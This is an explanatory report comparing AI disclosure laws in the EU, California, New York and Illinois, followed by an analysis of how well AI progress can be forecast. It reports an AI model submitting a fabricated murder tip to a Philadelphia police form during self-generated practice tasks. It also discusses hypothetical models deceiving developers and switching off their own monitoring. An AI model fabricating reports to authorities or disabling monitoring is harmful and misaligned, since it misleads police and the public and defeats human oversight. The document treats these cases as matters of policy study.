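UK AISI can test a closed model only if the developer agrees. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have made some disclosure compulsory instead. Their laws require similar documents but differ in how quickly companies must report, how large the penalties are and whether anyone checks the contents.

### Four laws compared

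The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation ready for regulators, with some exemptions for open-source models, and all providers must publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a compute threshold, the provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out specific steps for meeting these duties. Companies can decline to sign it, as Meta did, but must then show that they comply in some other way.

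Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for many "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, warns its members that this is not a general slowdown, because the AI Office's full powers of investigation and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Office also became the only supervisor of AI systems made by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model. It therefore supervises ChatGPT as well as the model behind it, while national authorities supervise most apps that other firms build on that model.

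The three American laws closely resemble one another. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as going a significant step further because it requires outside audits. SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027, but its most demanding duties start a year later.

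The table compares the AI Act and its code with the state laws set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of general-purpose models, especially those with "systemic risk" | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | As in California | As in California |
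| What the public sees | Summary of training data; under the code, shortened risk documents where needed | A plan for managing catastrophic risks; a report on each new model | As in California | As in California, with the plan due from 2028; a redacted audit report |
| What officials see in confidence | Technical documents on request; under the code, a full risk report on each model | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | As in California | As in California |
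| Who receives reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and, for incidents and audits, the attorney general |
| Deadline for incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
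| Who checks the contents | The Commission can demand documents and test the model | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | An outside auditor, every year from 2028 |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $16.9 billion works out to $1 million roughly every eight minutes. Three per cent of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion.

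The state laws also let a company write the plan it must follow. A company can be fined for departing from its plan, but it can change the plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the plans required in New York and California identical, although New York's text adds that companies must describe their methods "in detail".

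These laws matter beyond the three states because a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for one state. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. OpenAI supports the laws as the basis of a national standard and calls the approach "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

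### Which tools test a company's statement

A law can require companies to publish documents, report to officials in confidence, provide documents or access on demand, or undergo independent audits. With the first two, the company decides what to write. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed a test of whether it could help make a pathogen, but staff had left the model's safeguards on, so the test measured refusals rather than ability. Whether the report was public or confidential, its readers would see only that the model had failed.

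An official who can demand a company's test logs could discover a mistake, but only if they already suspect something or happen to ask for the right file. An auditor examines the company's records on a schedule, whether or not anyone is suspicious. Outsiders can test some published claims, but not claims about models used only in-house.

All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to read its reports carefully, but someone, perhaps an employee, still has to discover the false statement. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers or violations, but only those whose job is to deal with the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who trains models would have to rely on general whistleblower law. New York's final act left out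 whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Earlier versions of the Californian and New York laws also included audits. A California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 describes annual audits that would have begun in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed them before the bill passed. Illinois kept its audits, which start in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a broader shift from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification.

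An Illinois auditor can see all the material reasonably needed for the audit, including the unredacted originals of published documents. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. However, the company chooses the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year.

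The audit also covers only whether the company has met its legal duties, including its duty to follow its own plan, and how good its internal controls are. A company with an undemanding plan could pass without anyone retesting its model. The European Commission has a broader power because it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. But it has no duty to examine every model, and it will not catch many errors if it rarely uses this power.

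### The FTC's demands

Governments can also obtain documents under laws that aren't specific to AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long been able to investigate unfair or deceptive practices across most of the economy. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

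Such a power makes published documents more useful. If a company announces that it reviews all its agents' activity and its internal records show that it reviews only a tenth of it, the FTC can treat the announcement as a deceptive claim to customers. Without the announcement, the agency would have less to compare the records with.

But such an investigation is a poor substitute for regular monitoring. The FTC has to look for harm or deception, so a dangerous model that nobody has misdescribed may be outside its reach. The public learns little while the investigation is under way, and the subpoenas don't show that either company broke the law. The agency also chooses whom to investigate, and the president appoints its commissioners. Anthropic already had poor relations with the administration, so people will wonder whether a demand aimed at its executives is about safety or politics. An annual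 audit of every large developer leaves officials less room to single out a company they dislike.

### What counts as an incident, and when the clock starts

The state laws share a definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
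- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

The first item would not cover a spy who copied a frontier model's weights without hurting anyone. The European code is stricter here and calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

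Each deadline runs from when the company learns certain facts. In California, the 15 days start when it discovers the incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York's text lists both that moment and the moment the company determines that an incident has occurred, without specifying which applies if they differ, though the new office could settle this in its rules. Under the European code, the period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

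When the reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose an engineer finds a log on 1 March that shows a model switching off its own monitoring, and investigators confirm this on 12 March. In Illinois the period probably starts on 1 March, so the report is due on 4 March. A company in California could argue that it discovered the incident only on 12 March, which would make its report due on 27 March.

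The first report can be short. Illinois asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a plain description, and the company can amend the report later. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

From January 2027, a developer active in all three states will have to meet the 72-hour deadline. It could still tell New York after three days and California after fifteen. New York's office may share reports with other governments, so California could find out sooner if New York did so.

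The public will learn much less, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and instead publish annual summaries with anonymised totals. The first summaries are due in January 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and in 2029 in Illinois. There are so few frontier developers that an agency may have to leave out even the type of incident to avoid identifying the company.

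### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. WKSN's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* explains that the model was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had instructed it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

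The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide detectives. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) reports that the department also called on technology companies to prevent their systems from sending fabricated information to police.

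The police had the tip in their system for 81 days without knowing that a machine had written it. Anthropic discovered this after 72 days and messaged the police nine days later.

No disclosure law clearly required Anthropic to report the tip. Nobody died or was injured, and the model did not deceive its developer to escape controls. But the dates show how much the different deadlines would have achieved if the incident had qualified:

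| Rule applied to the tip | Clock starts | Latest date to report |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days from discovery, as in California | 28 September | 13 October |
| 72 hours from reasonable belief, as in Illinois | 28 September | 1 October |
| What happened | – | 7 October |

Anthropic would have met California's deadline with six days to spare and missed the Illinois one by six days. The stricter Illinois rule would have shortened the 81 days only to 75. A government that wants earlier reports has to make companies review their models' actions sooner. If Anthropic had reviewed every form its models submitted within a week, it would have found the tip by 25 July, and a 72-hour deadline would have required it to tell Philadelphia by 28 July.

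None of the state laws requires such a review. Large developers must describe how they identify incidents, but they choose the method. This favors careless companies, which find fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. Anthropic found the tip, told the police and the White House, and received bad publicity for it. A rival that never checked its logs would have had nothing to report. An official who compared the two companies' incident counts could easily misjudge which was safer.

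Audits could reduce this advantage if auditors focused on the visits most likely to involve incidents. Suppose a company's models have made a million visits to websites, and 50 of them involved incidents that the company missed. An auditor who checks 1,000 visits at random has about a 5% chance of finding at least one. If all 50 were among the 20,000 visits in which a model submitted a form, checking 1,000 of those at random would give a 92% chance. Cities could also detect some cases themselves if AI agents identified themselves to the websites they use. In the case of the tip, the police would at least have known who sent it.

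### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after Anthropic discovered the tip, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a safety agreement at the White House. OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia also signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the agreement as a single page that sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. Donald Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

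The companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also said they would work to keep their tools from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. The agreed audits go further than the Illinois audit in one respect, because they concern the AI's behaviour and not only the company's compliance with its plan. A thorough auditor would investigate, for example, why a model instructed to practise on web pages was writing to homicide detectives.

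But the accord is voluntary. A company that breaks it faces no fine, and can choose an easy test or a friendly auditor without breaking a law. Trump said he was considering a board of ten people to police AI safety but did not name any members. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Until it does, the accord gives officials no right to documents that a company wants to keep private, but it gives the FTC and the press another public promise to compare with the companies' behaviour.

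The signatories also disagreed with the White House about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's reply

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

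Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that an industry steers its regulator for its own benefit, for example by supporting rules that keep out competitors. The worry is reasonable. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but about 0.03% for Anthropic at its current revenue rate. Anthropic also already employs people who write risk assessments, so a law modelled on its practice would be cheaper for it than for a newcomer.

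Other parts of the plan fit the charge less well. Evaluators inside the laboratory could find and report things Anthropic would prefer to keep quiet, and the company with the strongest model would have to wait first. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, in September. Leading companies might agree because rules would protect their position, or because each wants to be more careful but fears the others would overtake it.

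The risk of capture depends more on a law's details than on the motives of the person proposing it. Capture is less likely if a public body, rather than the companies, writes the tests, chooses the testers and decides when a newcomer may train a model, and if small firms are exempt. Sacks's objection is therefore a good reason to look closely at the power to block training, which could hurt a challenger badly, but a weak argument against outside testing of companies that are already large. Companies have more control over their own supervision under the voluntary accord than they would under Amodei's law.

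### Secrets, small firms and too many reports

Companies object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. The state laws let them redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York developers must describe and justify each redaction where possible and keep the original for five years. Redaction is sensible for documents that competitors can read, but Illinois applies the same rule to officials, who receive only a redacted copy of the audit report. If an auditor found a serious weakness and the company redacted it as a trade secret, the agency would see the reason for the redaction but not the weakness. Officials should get the full report, since the state already trusts them with confidential summaries of the risks of internal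 use.

The security objection is stronger. A file of incident reports could show criminals which attacks work, and from 2027 agencies in three states will hold such files. California and Illinois limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. Short first reports also help, because officials can learn that an attack happened without learning how to repeat it. Sending all three states' reports to a single recipient would leave fewer places to break into. The laws would allow this if the federal government adopted an equivalent rule on incident reporting, which companies could then follow instead. Illinois would accept the federal rule only if it also required audits.

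The state laws mostly address the complaint about costs to small firms. Universities and ordinary start-ups don't train models large enough for the laws to apply. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents and publish a simple notice for each new model, giving facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It does not need a risk plan or an audit.

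The exemption may be too generous. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, train a frontier model and sell nothing, and it would still count as small because the test is revenue. If it failed to report an incident, it would break the law but avoid the main fines, which apply only to large developers. A legislature could close the gap by also counting spending on training.

When deadlines are short and fines are high, companies may report every odd result, which makes the important ones harder to find. But under the present definition, the state offices are more likely to receive too few reports than too many. The false tip in Philadelphia would not have reached them, and many other near misses won't either.

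Aviation deals with this by separating accidents from near misses. American aircraft operators must report accidents immediately, while pilots and other staff can report smaller problems confidentially to a system run by NASA, which receives about 100,000 such reports a year. AI developers could report serious incidents within 72 hours and send a count of lesser ones every three months, along with the number of tasks their models carried out. An official could then calculate each developer's incident rate.

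## How well can AI progress be forecast, and can governments do it?

The disclosure laws mostly cover existing models, but officials also have to prepare for future ones. A ministry planning a retraining scheme or a power line has to look several years ahead. Forecasters extrapolate trends, survey experts, hold forecasting tournaments or write scenarios.

### What each method assumes

Extending a trend assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue. The best-established trends are scaling laws, which in their simplest form look like this:

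error = a × compute^(−b)

Researchers can forecast a language model's error, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, with the formula error = *a* × compute^(−*b*). They estimate *a* and *b* from small training runs. If *b* is 0.05, about the value OpenAI researchers published in 2020, ten times as much compute reduces the error by 11%. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's error accurately from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. Officials care more about whether a model can do things like break into a hospital's network, and no equally reliable formula links such skills to the error. The forecast also requires a separate estimate of how much compute developers will buy.

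Expert surveys are based on the assumptions that people who understand a technology also know where it is heading, and that they all read the question the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, had to revise a report because one question asked panellists to predict other people's later judgement. A panellist who was sure that 30% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had advanced rapidly would answer "30%" as a forecast of that vote, even if they thought rapid progress very unlikely.

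In a forecasting tournament, people estimate how likely events are to happen by a deadline, with a clear test of whether they did, and the organisers score the answers. This shows who forecasts well over a year or two. Governments would like to use the same people for longer-range questions, which assumes that the skill carries over.

A scenario is a detailed story of how events might unfold. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, follows AI systems that automate AI research within a few years. Scenarios help officials find weak points in a plan, but they usually don't include probabilities. Each added detail also makes the story less likely to come true, even though it makes it more vivid.

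### The length of a task

The most influential trend since 2025 comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each model six times on every task. It then fits a curve, which can be written as

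chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^k)

The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours and succeeded at 80% of tasks that were about 3.1 hours long. If the horizon was exactly 16 hours, *k* is 0.84, and the model should succeed at 91% of one-hour tasks and about a third of 40-hour tasks. The horizon does not measure how long the model can work alone, because it usually finishes tasks much faster than a person would.

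METR previously estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the 2026 data, found that it was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not happened by November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

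A work year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a work week, or 5.6 doublings. The date at which models would reach it depends heavily on which doubling time an official picks:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon of one work year, starting from 40 hours in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | Early 2030 |
| 4 months | 8 times | Autumn 2028 |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | Summer 2028 |

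The trend also depends on uncertain measurements of how long people need for each task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger called ErnestScribbler allowed for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move the dates in the table by four to eight months, much less than the choice of doubling time does.

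Increasing task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Progress in the underlying ability could be uneven even if METR's chart shows a steady line.

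### Clean tasks and ordinary work

Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added longer and more open-ended work. The models did worse on work that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and coding but hard when success takes months to confirm or nobody agrees on what counts as success.

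Results from OpenAI's own research work are similar. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses such figures to argue that trends like METR's badly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam estimates from benchmarks that in September the leading models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes. The ratio is uncertain because the 26.7 hours is converted from an index of other benchmarks, and some of OpenAI's internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But some overstatement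 would be consistent with METR's finding that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result.

A security agency has good reason to take the fast trend seriously, because a break-in either works or fails. A labour ministry that applied the same trend to office work would probably expect change too soon.

### The Brier score

A forecast of 20% can be reasonable even if the event happens, so tournament organisers judge forecasters with scores such as the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

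The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subject, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to this outcome: 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. As a yes-or-no question, this gives Brier scores of

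superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95
experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84

If AI had not reached gold level in time, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, and the superforecasters would have narrowly won.

The score rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is *p* and a forecaster states *f*, the average score over many such events is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first part, which is zero when *f* equals *p*. Setting *f* above or below *p* makes the expected score worse. The second part depends on the question and is largest when the chance is 50%, so a forecaster who takes on uncertain questions will look worse than one who answers near-certain ones. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore adjusts Brier scores for difficulty when forecasters have answered different questions, as described in its *How well can large language models predict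 the future?*

The tournament also asked about three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts). The table scores each result as a yes-or-no event:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score | Experts' probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| MATH result | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
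| MMLU result | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Both groups did worse than somebody who had answered 50% each time. The superforecasters' numbers imply a 1-in-32,000 chance of this combination of results, and the experts' a 1-in-500 chance, but these figures assume that the four questions were independent. Rapid progress in language models raised all four results together, so it is fairer to treat the table as one large misjudgement about the speed of AI than as four separate ones.

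### Other track records

Across all 38 tournament questions that had resolved, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. The institute also found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term dangers, so governments have little reason from these results to trust one side's estimate of extinction risk over another's.

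Later forecasts of AI capability have often been too low as well. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that METR's longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, she called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By November the horizon had reached about 40 hours, the top of her range.

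The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel had a similar experience. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When it opened, the longest tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time took people 1.5 hours. Experts predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of December, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

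The experts' median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour tasks at this success rate was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Extrapolating from 1.5 hours with even the old doubling time of seven months would have given autumn 2027. The panellists evidently expected progress to slow. It may still slow, but it had not begun to when they answered.

Panellists also estimated when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. This meant a product that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human work. The median expert named 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Officials could easily misread these dates, which are conditional on the panel reaching such agreement this century. Both groups gave that a median probability of 80%, which implies a chance of roughly 40%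 by 2050.

An earlier round of the panel already looks badly out of date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025. According to Bazir, they gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. There are seven of these mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. If that chance were spread evenly over the period, it would have been about 4% in the first year. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

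Bold yearly predictions are harder to assess. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the industry, counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among its 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024. For 2025 it had 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses. Because the predictions don't include probabilities, nobody can calculate a Brier score for them or tell how hard each hit was to predict.

### Benchmarks that last about a year

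Measuring a trend in AI progress requires a test that still separates good models from better ones. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When it was released in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles, while frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

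A forecaster's answer in March to whether any model would pass 90% by the end of November could therefore have been right or wrong, depending on which setup the organisers meant. A government that tested models once a year might have missed the entire rise in scores.

Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark that OpenAI paid for, took slightly longer to saturate. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). With scores this close to 100%, the tier cannot show further progress in mathematics, however large.

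METR's tasks reached the same limit, and in February METR (2026) called even its expanded set nearly saturated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, so the estimate of Mythos Preview's time horizon had a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Small decisions about the analysis also began to affect the estimates more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

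Longer tasks are expensive to time. If three people each spend 40 hours on a task at $100 an hour, timing it costs $12,000, and timing a hundred such tasks costs $1.2 million. That is 12% of the $10 million that Congress gave the American testing centre for a year. If AI keeps improving at its recent rate, the set might be useful for only a year or so. Governments can reduce the cost by estimating some of the times instead of measuring them, but then the trend depends partly on guesses.

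### What outsiders can't see

Forecasters outside the companies work from released models and published results. METR warns that its time-horizon chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, and evaluating a model takes at least a week or two. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that keeps a model in-house for six months before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would have models with about three times the time horizon of those available to the public.

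If the delay between companies' internal and public models grows, progress measured from public models looks slower than it is. A constant delay does not affect the measured growth rate. Suppose the delay grows from one month to seven over two years. Public models would then show only 18 months of progress in 24 months, and a true doubling time of 3.6 months would look like 4.8. Officials might conclude that AI progress was slowing when companies were instead holding back their models for longer.

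Inside access helps only if the evaluator can publish what it finds. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Newsroom America gives the result as perhaps a factor of two. This is one of the most important inputs to any long-range forecast, since faster research would produce better models sooner. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is a legitimate concern. METR also thought much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which makes it more important for outside forecasters to see it themselves.

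Companies can also control how a forecasting question is resolved. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI had chosen the goal, the definition and the test. Its definition includes well-defined tasks, done under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it specifies no success rate. Two months later, a second OpenAI post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), released the internal data behind the 46% figure for much shorter tasks done without help. The two statements are compatible, but anyone who had made a forecast about the September goal would have had to rely on OpenAI's word to learn whether it was correct.

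OpenAI also says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A government that wants to use this date should agree with the company now on what would count as one.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

Company staff know about unreleased models, so their expectations might substitute for the data. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic employees and the American public many of the same questions in *The AI expectations gap*. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults were surveyed in August.

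| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% of adults | 91% |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of adults who use AI at work | 59% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |

The samples are too large for chance to explain the gap between 39% and 91%. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so their disagreement is mainly about the future. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

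The survey cannot show who is right. The 91% is a share of people, not the probability staff gave the discovery. If every employee thought the discovery just over 50% likely, the share might be even higher. There is also no agreed test of a Nobel-level discovery. Half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to two Google DeepMind researchers for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and people could argue about whether the system or its makers made the discovery.

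Staff might be more confident because they have seen better models. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, programmers use AI for the work it does best, and employees often own shares. Staff who answered may also have been more enthusiastic than those who didn't. Anthropic published the results in the month it filed its share prospectus, though it also published the public's much lower figure.

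A government could separate some of these explanations by asking employees and outside forecasters to predict the same events over the next six months, such as scores on a private test. If employees with access to unreleased models predicted much more accurately than colleagues without it, they would probably have useful knowledge. If both groups of employees were about equally accurate but expected much more AI progress by 2030 than outsiders did, self-selection or company culture would be a better explanation.

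The answers can greatly change economic forecasts. The Korean summary reports that when the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median forecast of American economic growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference. A finance ministry should not base its budget on the optimism of one company's employees, but it could use the two figures to check whether its tax and pension plans would work under either outcome.

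### Forecasting inside government

American intelligence agencies did much to make forecasting a measurable skill. From 2011 to 2015, their research agency, IARPA, ran a tournament in which university teams forecast world events, such as elections and wars. IARPA measured their accuracy with Brier scores. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won and called its best performers superforecasters. Training forecasters, putting them in teams and giving more weight to forecasts from people with good records all improved accuracy.

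There is little public evidence for the often-repeated claim that superforecasters beat analysts with classified information by about 30%, and part of the difference came from how the organisers combined individual forecasts. The intelligence agencies also ran an internal prediction market, in which officers traded on the probability of events, but it closed in 2020.

That year the British government opened its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, for officials across departments. In its first year, about 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. Such a platform can draw on officials who have seen confidential information, and it keeps a record of who was right. Its questions have mostly been about geopolitics, and a good record on those would not show that the same officials can forecast AI. Superforecasters did poorly on that subject.

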